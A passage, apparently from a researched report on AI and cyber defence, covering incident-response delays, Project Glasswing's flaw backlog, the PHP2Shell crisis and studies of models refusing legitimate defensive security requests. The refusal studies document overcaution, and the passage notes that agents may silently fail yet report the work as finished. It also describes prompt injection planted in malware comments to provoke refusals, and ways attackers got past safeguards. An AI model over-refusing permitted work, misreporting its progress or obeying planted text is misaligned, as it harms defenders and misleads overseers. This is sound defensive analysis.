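| Model investigates | 1 h | 1 h | 12 h | 14 h | intruder wins |
| Pre-authorised containment only | 1 h | 24 h | 1 h | 26 h | intruder wins |
| Both | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h | 3 h | defender wins |

The model saves 23 hours, but the defence still takes 14 hours and the intruder needs only five. Authority to act within an hour, agreed in advance, cuts the defence's total to three hours. Without the model, that authority would not be enough, because investigation alone would take longer than the intruder needs. Once investigation takes an hour, the defence can act in time if approval takes less than three hours.

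A twelve-hour delay is realistic if the alarm goes off at eight in the evening and the person who can authorise a shutdown arrives at eight the next morning. A security team that works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the time. An agent can monitor systems during those hours, but if it is only allowed to send a message, containment has to wait until someone responds. Even a manager who answers at night may not know which services depend on the system or whether they are allowed to shut it down.

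Pre-authorisation lets managers settle these arguments before an intrusion. They can decide which machines software may isolate by itself, for how long, and who can reverse the action. They might let it cut off an employee's laptop on suspicion, but require a call to a named person before it isolates the payment system. Permission to isolate laptops won't help if the intruder goes straight for the payment system, so someone still has to be available to answer that call.

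### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

The British government wants to automate some of this work nationally. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC announced Cyber Shield, a programme that would use AI agents to find weaknesses, detect and contain breaches, and share findings between organisations. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* lists six planned capabilities: reliable and explainable AI, federated agents, discovery and repair of flaws, coordinated detection and response, national scanning, and national mitigation. Futurescot reports that some of these need further research, including AI that system owners can trust to make safe changes in real time.

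The federated agents would cooperate across the country, but each organisation would control its own. This leaves decisions with the people who know what a shutdown would break, but it doesn't shorten the approval delay. Cyber Shield could warn a hospital within seconds and then have to wait for the hospital's managers to approve a response. Blocking known malicious websites nationally could avoid that delay because it doesn't require changes to each organisation's systems.

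Cyber Shield is still mostly a plan. The head of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, expects the new capability to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC was still looking for partners at the launch. Its annual review describes a programme "to build" these abilities (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026).

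The government has meanwhile tested AI on a smaller scale. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced the extension of two pilots that had helped detect possible threats and find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. These figures are more relevant to preventing intrusions than to stopping ones already under way. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are also working out how to respond to a major incident involving agents, which could develop faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

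Five years is a long time to wait for Cyber Shield at the current pace. SecurityWeek reported that when the NCSC announced it, the agency had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack across all stages of an intrusion in real systems. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face two days after the announcement.

### Trials that would settle the question

Researchers could run the same attacking agent many times against human, AI and mixed defences. This would be most useful on a network with simulated staff trying to do their jobs, where defenders lose points for disconnecting them. Some attacks should start at night without warning. Researchers could also vary how long defenders wait for approval, to show how much of the benefit of AI defence comes from better analysis and how much from permission to act.

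Tests need to be repeated because agents behave differently each time. If one defence succeeded in nine of 12 runs and another in six, chance could easily explain the difference.

Companies could run a simpler trial by giving analysts a model's help on a random half of real alerts and comparing their speed and errors with and without it. Because real attacks are rare, the companies would also need to hire testers to break in unannounced.

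## Can flaws be fixed as fast as models find them?

An organisation that may not catch an intruder in time has good reason to remove the flaws an intruder would use. Models now find flaws quickly, but each flaw stays useful to attackers until people have confirmed it, fixed it and installed the fix. In 2026 an AI-assisted audit of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, found a critical flaw in 12 days, and the fix took another ten weeks.

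### From discovery to installation

Someone first finds a possible flaw, often by having a model read a program's code. They then have to confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. Next, they report it privately to the people who maintain the program. The maintainers write and test a fix, then release it in a new version, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Finally, everyone who uses the program has to install the new version.

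Models speed up discovery the most, and they can help with confirmation. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the team uses OpenAI's restricted Daybreak Red service to check whether reported flaws have the claimed effect and to group reports that share a cause. But a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced.

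Models also create some of this work, because AI tools have made reports easy to write. Daubois warns that ruling out a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. The people who check reports often also write the fixes, so a flood of weak reports can delay repairs.

The time needed for a fix varies widely. Adding a missing check might take an afternoon, but changing a part of PHP that thousands of other programs rely on could break some of them. A model can propose several repairs, but the maintainers still have to decide which side effects to accept. Other people then have to install the fix, and in Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch.

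### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged the project with its verification scheme for security professionals in October.

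By late May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic acknowledged that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them. The company also searches open-source programs itself and publishes a ledger of the results. The security company VulnCheck has followed that ledger, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

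| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Only 0.6% of all findings were marked as fixed in November. This is weak evidence of how fast maintainers work, because most findings had apparently not reached them. In September, VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had sent only 9.8% of its findings to a maintainer. Of the findings listed publicly in November, 3% were marked as fixed. That is still very low, but most of the backlog was building up before findings reached maintainers, while Anthropic was checking them and preparing reports.

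The ledger also omits some fixes. VulnCheck searched other records and found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Projects usually publish a CVE once a fix is ready, so many of those flaws have probably been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 217 fixes that Poireault (2026) reported for the whole project, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, are therefore a minimum for one part of it.

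It is also unclear how many of the findings are real. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings that were checked were genuine. VulnCheck doubts this figure, partly because of the many duplicates, but a duplicate is normally a real flaw that somebody else had already found, so it doesn't count against the model's accuracy. The results for curl, the data-transfer program, are more troubling. Its maintainers received 34 reports from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to the projects that sign up for it. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. But curl is unusually well checked, so most projects would probably confirm a larger share.

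The duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in eight weeks, which suggests that different searchers are increasingly finding the same flaws. According to the scaling argument, this overlap helps defenders if they repair flaws promptly. If they don't, an attacker with a similar model may find a flaw that has been reported but not yet fixed.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims. The company cannot safely publish details of unfixed flaws, but it could publish how many it has checked and reported, and how long each step took. In another repair effort, Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, had remediated 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by early October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates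 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

### How a backlog forms

Suppose researchers confirm 500 flaws a week and maintainers fix 100. The backlog grows by 400 a week and reaches 4,000 after ten weeks. In general, with c flaws confirmed and f fixed each week, the backlog B after t weeks is:

B = (c − f) × t

If maintainers fix flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw that joins the queue after ten weeks will wait another 40 weeks. Fixing flaws as fast as researchers confirm them would only stop the queue from growing. If maintainers fixed 600 a week, they would need 40 weeks to clear the 4,000 flaws in the queue, because 500 more would arrive every week.

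A long queue may be harmless if maintainers fix the dangerous flaws first. Suppose 500 flaws are found each week, 50 of them dangerous, and a team can fix 100. If the team recognises every dangerous flaw, it can fix them all within the week, and the 4,000 flaws left in the queue after ten weeks will be minor. If it recognises only 80% of them, it misses ten a week, and up to 100 dangerous flaws could be in the queue after ten weeks. One repair can also fix several flaws with a common cause, so grouping reports well may save more time than writing patches faster.

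Anthropic's ledger gained about 1,500 findings and about two fixes a week between September and November. Those rates are rough, because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and misses some repairs. Models are working through decades of old code for the first time, so discoveries could slow once they have found most of the flaws they can, and might speed up again with a better model.

### Automated repair

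The American defence research agency DARPA tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what each system had missed. By DARPA's figures, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

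These systems are now more than a year old, so writing a plausible patch is no longer the hardest part of many repairs. But the competition judged patches with tests prepared in advance, so a patch could pass and still break a program the testers had not thought of. PHP's maintainers worried about that risk for two years.

Current research pairs attacking agents with defending ones to repair whole networks as well as single programs. The attacker looks for a route through a copy of the network, the defender closes it, and the attacker tries again. The same attack either works again or fails, which gives the defender the clear signal of success that Chismon said defence usually lacks. Practice rounds held weeks before any real intrusion could also prompt the password changes and network divisions that mattered most in earlier contests between agents.

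The defending agent also needs a penalty for breaking things. After each repair, a test could check whether staff can still sign in, send email and take payments. Even then, a failed attack would show only that the attacking agent found no way in during the time it had. Zero Energy's builders had hardened it for months, and a newer model still broke in.

### The PHP emergency

PHP powers about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found, a developer noticed a second one. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, allowing a new kind of attack or forcing changes to many add-ons. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the problem. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix kept stopping and restarting.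 The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, called the delay a "structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

A person first spotted the fault in PHP in 2024. The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 and reported on 11 August that an outsider could use the fault to run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported a further way to exploit it on 24 August. PHP's maintainers had scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but they learned how dangerous the fault was only from these reports. In this case, models helped more by showing that attackers could use the fault than by finding it.

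Fixing the flaw became the top priority. The foundation planned a coordinated disclosure, in which large web hosts and software distributors get the fix early under an embargo, so that many websites are safe before attackers learn of the flaw. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the CVE numbers of this flaw and a related one, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, began to circulate online. A forum user who had broken the embargo said they had not known about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after the company deleted it.

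PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged. Early on the 21st, Chainguard, a company that distributes software packages, released its version before everyone else. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. Amazon later confirmed that somebody had tried to exploit the flaw before the release. That supports the case for urgency, but publishing the fix early protected only Chainguard's customers and let attackers study it while other users waited.

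Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the biggest sites affected. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many operators first had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. An accurate list of their own software would have helped them, but a model that writes patches faster would have made little difference.

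Many machines could not install the fix because PHP no longer supports their versions. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported an unsupported version. That is about 15%, but many servers don't reveal their version. Cisco Talos thought roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

Accounts of the attacks seem to conflict, probably because many people tried to exploit the flaws and few succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. But Whittaker saw no wave of mass hacking by 30 October, and SC Media UK reached the same conclusion in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adrian Sanabria, a security specialist, wrote in the second week that the flaws had been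 exploited on decoy servers but that he knew of no breaches. The public exploits did not seem to work, and the researchers with working ones had kept them private.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of known breaches doesn't show that it had. The flaws were hard to exploit, large hosts had patched early, and many operators had shut down sites or updated within hours. Any of these could explain the outcome. Operators also could not have known on 21 October that the public exploits would fail. Whittaker thinks defenders were lucky and may not be next time.

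The October fix was also incomplete. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), PHP released patches for seven critical flaws on 19 November, including one that the October fix had not fully closed. Operators who had rushed to update in October had to update again four weeks later.

### When time to exploit starts and stops

The PHP case also shows how much a figure for time to exploit depends on the starting point. The first known attempt on 17 October gives very different results:

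| Start of the interval | Date | Time to the first known attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers report the flaw privately | 11 August | 67 days |
| Its CVE number leaks | 20 October | minus 3 days |
| PHP releases the fix | 21 October | minus 4 days |

PHP's maintainers had more than two months from the private report, but an ordinary website owner had no patch to install until four days after the first attempt.

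Mandiant counts the days from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation, and its mean for 2025 was minus seven. The mean can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, another five days after and a third 14 days after, the mean is minus seven days but the median is plus five. An organisation that patched within four days would have fixed two of the three in time. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, though some attacks probably went unnoticed.

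BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* describes a study by Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, of more than 750 incidents in 2025. The 72 minutes is how long attackers took to remove data once inside a network, down from 285 the year before. It does not measure how soon a new flaw becomes dangerous.

The 2026 Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2026) includes the average time before someone attacks an exposed cloud workload (a program that runs on rented servers and that outsiders can reach). This interval starts when a customer puts the program online, and the attacker may use a guessed password or a ten-year-old flaw. A short interval would show that attackers scan the internet constantly, even if they took months to exploit new flaws.

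Microsoft recommends that organisations judge themselves by time to mitigate instead of by the number of patches they install. A mitigation is anything that blocks an attack, such as closing off a vulnerable page until a patch is ready. Websites that went offline on 21 October mitigated the PHP flaws within hours, even if they installed the update much later.

### How hurried patching causes outages

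A hurried patch can shut down a website by accident, because patches change how a program behaves and other software may depend on the old behaviour. Administrators normally install patches on a test system first to see what breaks. In a rush, they may skip this step or install many patches at once, and if something then fails, they have to work out which patch caused it.

An outage at the US National Security Agency in November 2026 shows that even expert organisations have this problem. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the race to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the wider series of outages that month.

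An organisation can limit the damage from a faulty patch by patching in stages. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and a patch that will crash every one of them. If it updates them all at once, the whole business stops. If it updates 20 and watches them for four hours, it loses only those 20. The other 980 remain open to attack during that time, so the delay is worthwhile only if attackers are unlikely to reach them first. The right choice may be different for an internal payroll server and a public website.

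Better testing would shorten the wait. If a model can try a patch on a realistic copy of a company's systems in 20 minutes, the company has to choose between speed and caution less often. Few companies keep such a copy, and they would have to do the work of building one before an emergency.

### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

The advice that followed the NCSC's warning of 1 December 2026 was to patch in hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. To patch that fast, most organisations would need automatic updates, a current list of their software and standing permission to restart systems.

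The PHP dates show why the advice has two parts. A website owner who installed the update six hours after its release was still exposed for about four days, counting from the first known attempt. One who took 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, was exposed for about 47. Fast patching removed more than 90% of the exposure, but it could not protect anyone during the first four days and did nothing for machines that will never get a patch.

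Taking a system off the internet addresses both gaps. A public website has to stay reachable, but Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and the control pages of office equipment, which he considers low risk as long as strangers cannot reach them. Most staff would not notice if a storage device's control page disappeared from the internet, so this may be the easiest improvement for a small organisation. It is also less likely to cause an outage than patching the device, provided someone first checks who uses the page remotely.

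### The records that are missing

To find out whether repair is keeping up with discovery, researchers would need to know, for a single set of flaws, when each was found, confirmed, reported and fixed, when the fix was released, when half and then 90% of users had installed it, and when the first attack came. The most useful result would be the share of dangerous flaws that most users had patched before the first attack. Averages from Mandiant, Verizon and VulnCheck can't provide this share because each covers different flaws.

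Anthropic could supply the early dates for its own findings without describing any unfixed flaw. Its Glasswing partners could do the same for their products, which would show whether companies that control their own code repair it much faster than volunteers do. Web hosts and cloud companies can best report on patch installation because they can see which versions their customers run. They could also count the patches that had to be withdrawn or caused an outage, since faster repairs are less useful if they break the system.

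Searching the same programs again with each new model would also help show whether maintainers can keep up. If each model finds fewer serious flaws in code that earlier models have checked, maintainers may eventually catch up at their present pace. If the number stays high, they will need far more people, or ways to fix flaws with much less human work.

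## Do safety refusals hinder defenders more than attackers?

PHP's maintainers use a restricted OpenAI service to confirm reported flaws, because showing that a flaw is real can look like preparing an attack. Most defenders use ordinary hosted models, which may refuse such work. Several tests have measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests. Nobody has measured how much refusals slow attackers, so the evidence on attackers comes from providers' own tests, a few real cases and what attackers do after a model refuses their requests.

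### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The study covers three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

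The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing weaknesses, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. A student who asks how a malicious program survives a restart uses the same words as someone who wants to write one, while a student searching a log usually doesn't sound like an attacker.

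Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. But these percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word and that those requests account for about one refusal in eight, so most refusals must have had another cause. A request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better (0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) than the listed words and claims of authority did (0.572).

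The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authority, for example by saying they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to leave out the claim, the 21.8% rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model sometimes answers a question it refused the first time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may signal a sensitive subject, or that models may have learnt to associate it with attackers, who make it too. Caution about such claims is reasonable, since the GTG-1002 group got help from Claude by posing as a security firm. Requests that combined a claim of authority with an attack-related word had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published figures imply that there were only about ten of them.

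*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that describing an attack already in progress helped a little. The benefit disappeared when the student also used attack-related words or claimed authority.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because software identified refusals by looking for typical phrases. In a check of 200 answers, it classed 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classed only 35% that way. That sample contained far more refusals than the full set, so the overall rate can't be scaled down in proportion. The differences between tasks are large enough that even substantial errors of this kind wouldn't erase them, provided the software made similar mistakes on each task.

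### How refusals add up over an investigation

An investigation takes many requests. If a model refuses each one with probability r, and the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in n requests is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If refusals were independent, an analyst who made ten malware analysis requests would have a 98.5% chance of at least one refusal, given the 34.3% refusal rate for that task. But similar requests tend to be refused together. Campbell and colleagues compared each request with the ten others closest to it in meaning. The models refused 32.7% of these similar requests when they had refused the original, and 12.3% when they had answered it. An analyst's ten questions about one malicious program are likely to resemble each other, so the model may refuse most of them or hardly any.

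The true chance of at least one refusal in ten requests about the same program could therefore be much lower than 98.5%. If a model refused either every question about a program or none, the chance would be 34.3%. If it refused 60% of questions about half of all programs and 8.6% about the other half, the average refusal rate would still be 34.3%, but the chance of at least one refusal would be about 80%.

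The analyst would meet 3.4 refusals on average in all three cases, but they would cause different problems. Someone who gets no answers at all will soon try another model. Scattered refusals are easier for a person to work around, but a single one may stop an automated investigation. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent, unlike a person, may fail silently and report the job as finished. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* adds that handing the problem to a person takes time, and the attacker may finish first.

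### What current models refuse

Hosted models have become stricter since 2024, at least about exploits. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 known flaws. For each flaw, it made three separate requests: find and explain the flaw in the code, build a minimal demonstration that it is real, and build a working exploit. Three security experts rated how far each demonstration would take someone towards an attack. The paper classed all requests for explanations and for the 157 less dangerous demonstrations as safe, and the other 703 requests as risky.

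Five of the seven hosted models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The table shows two of these five models. Its explanation figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused to explain a flaw | Refused less dangerous demonstrations | Refused risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 49% | 100% | 100% |
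| Three open-weight models | under 1% of all requests | | |

GPT-6 Astra in effect followed a simple rule of explaining flaws but never demonstrating them. Programmers can still use it for much of their code review, but maintainers can't use it to confirm a reported flaw. Opus 5.5 refused about half the requests for an explanation, which hinders defensive work much more. None of the hosted models distinguished well between less and more dangerous demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.8 even refused the less dangerous ones more often (93.0% against 75.8%).

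The experts also found that line hard to draw. When Saebo and colleagues compared their ratings in pairs, the two experts disagreed about 18% of the time on which side of the line the demonstration fell, so even a model that followed the line perfectly would disagree with some professionals.

The provider's filters or a switch to a weaker model accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals, whereas Campbell and colleagues had attributed the refusals they observed in 2024 to safety training. Filters are easier to adjust than models, so providers could quickly correct many of the mistaken refusals. Newer filters also tend to act sooner, which wastes less of an analyst's time. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens on a task before the refusal, while GPT-6 Astra refused at once in 863 of 865 cases.

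Stating a legitimate purpose still doesn't reliably help defenders. In a smaller test of five models, Saebo and colleagues added one of four explanations to the requests, such as that the user worked on a security team. Three models' responses hardly changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, which made it less useful to defenders who truthfully explained their purpose. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, so an attacker could get more help from it by lying.

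Safeguards can now block even log analysis, which the 2024 models never refused. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a test in which models searched 80,054 simulated log records and judged whether the data were real. Safeguards blocked Claude Fable in 21 of 31 attempts, although Talos used an account in Anthropic's verification programme. Talos therefore excluded Fable from the main comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every round. The test covered one unusual task in the summer, and Anthropic reorganised its programme in October, so the rate may have changed. But the result shows that verification doesn't guarantee an answer.

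A model can also be too strict and too permissive at once, so that its refusals hinder defenders without protecting anyone. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight somewhat older models on harmless practice targets and on realistic ones that imitated government, health, power and transport websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all the practice tasks in the test of unnecessary refusals and none of the realistic ones. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the realistic tasks. The models mostly relied on superficial signs of what a target was. An agent examined the target first and then refused in only 18 of 800 realistic trials.

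### Related models with and without refusals

A refusal rate doesn't show how much useful work a defender loses, because the model might have done the job badly anyway. To address this, *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary open-weight models with altered versions that rarely refuse, using one pair from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Both versions of each model usually gave usable answers when asked whether code contained a flaw, what type it was and where it was. The differences in accuracy were small, and neither version was consistently more accurate. The ordinary Gemma was right slightly more often about whether there was a flaw (58.4%, against 57.2% for the altered Gemma), while the altered Qwen was better at pointing to the faulty line. Its first choice was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the ordinary Qwen, but both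 rates are too low for an analyst to rely on.

The gap was much wider when Li and colleagues asked the Gemma models to repair 59 flaws in Java programs, wording each request three ways.

| Stage reached, out of 177 attempts | Ordinary Gemma | Altered Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch could be applied | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Patched program compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |
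| Patch passed all tests | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The last row represents two successful repairs against six, too few to show that one version is better at completing them. Most of the difference in the first row came from the wording of the request. With neutral wording, the ordinary model supplied 32 usable patches for the 59 flaws, not far below the altered model's 40, and it completed slightly more repairs than the altered model in Java, Python and C or C++. It supplied only 13 usable patches when the request mentioned authorisation and eight when the request used security terms. Refusal training therefore seems to have hindered defenders most when they described their work as security work, which professionals can hardly avoid doing.

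Other comparisons disagree about the size of the effect. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* reports that altering two Gemma models raised the larger one's success rate on security tasks from 0.7% to 14.0% and the smaller one's from zero to 10.7%. In November, *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared ordinary and altered versions of DeepSeek and GLM models on two sets of exploitation tasks and found no consistent advantage for the altered versions. The altered GLM solved 36 of 120 tasks in one set, against 22 for the ordinary version, but the two tied on the other set. The differences between the DeepSeek versions were not statistically significant on either set.

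These results probably differ because the ordinary models refused at different rates to begin with. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had another model search excerpts from 650 runs of the ordinary versions, and it found no refusals, although the excerpts were incomplete. In *CyberDualEval*, a closely related GLM model refused nothing. Removing refusals can't help much if a model hardly ever refuses. Altering the model to remove them may also change its abilities in other ways, so even a clear difference between two versions may not show the effect of refusals alone.

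All three studies used models without the filters that hosted providers add, so they can't show how much work a defender loses when a provider blocks a request. Blocking by providers is now by far the more common kind of refusal.

### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

Some attackers try to exploit refusals. The security company ESET found a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment, which is text that has no effect when the script runs. It contained an unrelated request that models normally decline. If a model scanning the file refused because of the comment, it might stop before reaching the malicious code. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker.

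This is a simple form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Models cannot reliably separate text they should analyse from instructions they should follow. ESET lists related cases in which attackers told the model to report the code as harmless, or added so much filler that the model might not reach the relevant part.

ESET gives no success rate for GuardBreaker, and the discovery of GuardBreaker shows only that one group thought the trick worth trying. The best available figures come from laboratory tests on Claude models in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026). Text with no function in the program, like GuardBreaker's comment, failed to mislead the model in all seven tests. But a trick that worked 35% of the time would fail seven times in a row about once in 20, so these tests can't rule out a useful success rate.

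Readable code that behaved like malware did make the models refuse in all 11 tests. This is more of a problem for defenders, because the malware they need to analyse contains such code. A model may refuse to examine a program because it recognises the program as malicious.

*Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes some countermeasures that check the material before the model reads it and others that compare the model's answer with the kind of answer the analyst expected. Checking the material beforehand works only partly. In earlier tests cited by *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), a filter caught all 20 planted instructions in one type of analysis-tool output but only 15 of 24 in another. Attackers who adapted to the filter evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. These tests concerned planted instructions in general, so a filter might do better or worse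 against text designed to provoke a refusal.

A more robust measure is to decide in advance how a scanner should treat a refusal. ESET advises that no single model should be able to declare code safe, that other models and people should check its verdict, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. A successful GuardBreaker comment hides malware if the scanner lets files through when the model gives no answer, but draws attention to it if the scanner holds those files for inspection. An attacker could still cause delays by sending many such files, because somebody has to inspect them.

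### What safeguards cost attackers

Safeguards can stop some requests. The five strictest hosted models in *CyberDualEval* gave no successful help with risky tasks. After Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to supply an exploit, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Infosecurity Magazine. That figure covers one technique Anthropic already knew about. An attacker can look for another, and neither test measured how long a determined person would need to find one.

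Real attackers have often met little resistance from models. Cisco Talos examined requests that some of them had made to coding agents and found no sophisticated attempts to trick the models. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the attackers usually just claimed to be acting legitimately, and the model complied. Those models may have had weaker or older safeguards than the strictest ones now in use. Still, similar claims worked for attackers but made the 2024 models less helpful to students. The two groups used different models and asked for different things, so the studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model's reaction to such a claim is weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

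Safeguards also expose attackers, and there is stronger evidence that they do this than that they stop attacks. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's campaign by monitoring Claude accounts, though only after the group had broken into a handful of organisations. Monitoring works even when the model answers, which weakens the case for very broad blocks. A provider could answer more borderline requests and still watch for patterns that suggest an attack, but an attacker would get the answers before being detected.

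Providers can no longer block or monitor an attacker who switches to an open-weight model. On the risky tasks in *CyberDualEval* that the researchers could check automatically, the three open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. Someone refused by all five strict hosted models could therefore have got working results for most of these tasks from an open-weight model. The tasks used known flaws, and the model received a description of the flaw before it built anything. Open-weight models trail hosted ones by more on whole intrusions, so losing access to a hosted model probably hinders an attacker more in a whole intrusion than in exploiting a published flaw.

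Attackers do seem to switch models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that state-backed groups moved to models they run themselves after providers banned them, but gives no numbers. The FBI found that Artex users mostly chose Chinese models, but this doesn't prove that they were avoiding refusals, because those models are also cheap.

Other attackers go to some trouble to keep using hosted models. Some use the illegal resellers that Martin reported on, and several in Anthropic's cases relied on stolen keys. If open-weight models were as good and as convenient, attackers would have little reason to buy or steal access. Refusals and classifiers may still apply to a resold account, but banning it hinders the attacker less, since they can buy another.

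Refusals therefore probably hinder some attackers much more than others. A novice who depends on one chatbot may give up after a refusal, while a group that already runs its own model is unaffected. An attacker who switches to another model loses the time it takes to switch, and is also held back by anything the second model does more slowly or can't do. No published study reports how many attackers fall into each group.

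### Comparing the costs to both sides

Refusals may delay defenders and still be worthwhile if they prevent enough attacks. Let q be the share of attacks that would succeed if models never refused security requests, and q′ the share of the remaining attacks that succeed when they do. If refusals prevent a share s of attacks from starting, they reduce the number of successful attacks when:

(1 − s) × q′ < q

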